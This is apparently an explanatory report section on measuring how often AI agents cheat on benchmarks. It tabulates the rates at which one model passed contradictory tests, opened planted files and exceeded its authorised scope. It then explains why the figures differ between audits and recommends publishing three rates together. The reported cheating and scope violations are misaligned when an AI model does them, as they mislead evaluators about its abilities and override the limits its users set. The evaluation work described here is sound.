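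Results for a single model show how much the test matters. Roth and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6 Sol on EvilGenie and on ImpossibleBench, whose tests contradict the instructions, so that an agent can pass only by violating them. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* adds a figure from OpenAI's simulation of real use:

| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
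| ImpossibleBench | Passing tests that contradict the instructions | 78–100% |
| OpenAI's test of scope | Going beyond the authorised target | 48% |
| Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench, no warning | Opening the planted files | 34.5% |
| Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench, general warning | Opening the planted files | 15.9% |
| EvilGenie | Cheating on programming problems | At most 2% |
| Simulated use on OpenAI employees' coding tasks | An action that a reasonable user would strongly object to | 0.25% |

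(The ranges for ImpossibleBench and EvilGenie cover all four models that Roth and colleagues tested there.)

Each of these figures is specific to its test, not a model's overall cheating rate. The tests differ in what counts as cheating, how easy it is, whether the instructions forbid it and whether the agent has an honest way to succeed. The ranking of the models also changes from test to test. Of the four models that took all three of Roth and colleagues' tests, GLM-5.2 opened the planted files most often but cheated least on ImpossibleBench.

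Tests on similar subjects don't necessarily produce comparable cheating rates either. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 on AISI's security tasks. On the Cybench puzzles, Kouremetis and colleagues found that the same model attempted to cheat in 56.5%, 30.4% or 8.7% of runs, depending on the instructions. Earlier audits of Cybench reported cheating in 0.3% of logs and in 3.4% of *successful* runs. The newer figures are higher partly because they include failed attempts and any search for a puzzle's solution, even one that found nothing.

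### Three rates to publish together

Testers should publish the raw success rate, the audited success rate with cheated passes counted as failures, and the share of runs in which the agent attempted to cheat. Any one of these figures can mislead on its own. At baseline in the security audit, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both passed 19 of 23 puzzles. The audited count was 8 for Opus 4.8 and 15 for GPT-5.5, which makes GPT-5.5 look far more capable. But Opus 4.8 had attempted to cheat on 15 puzzles and GPT-5.5 on only 5, so the audited count was a much weaker measure of what Opus 4.8 could do. Under the standard instructions, Opus 4.8 solved 20 puzzles legitimately and GPT-5.5 solved 17.

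To interpret a reported cheating rate, readers need to know what the testers counted as cheating, how the testers looked for it, what the instructions prohibited and which tools the agent had. If the testers hand-check a random sample of runs, including runs that the detector did not flag, they can estimate how much cheating the detector misses. Without this check, a low cheating rate may only mean that the detector was poor.

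NIST points out that leaving a loophole open is also unfair to models that don't use it. The best remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again, so that testers can see what the agent does without it instead of guessing. According to NIST, the company Scale AI found that models' performance fell by about 15% when it blocked a website that hosted many of the test questions. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Kouremetis and colleagues report that tightening that benchmark's environment reduced exploits by 87.7%. Testers still have to read transcripts after a repair, because some exploits can remain.
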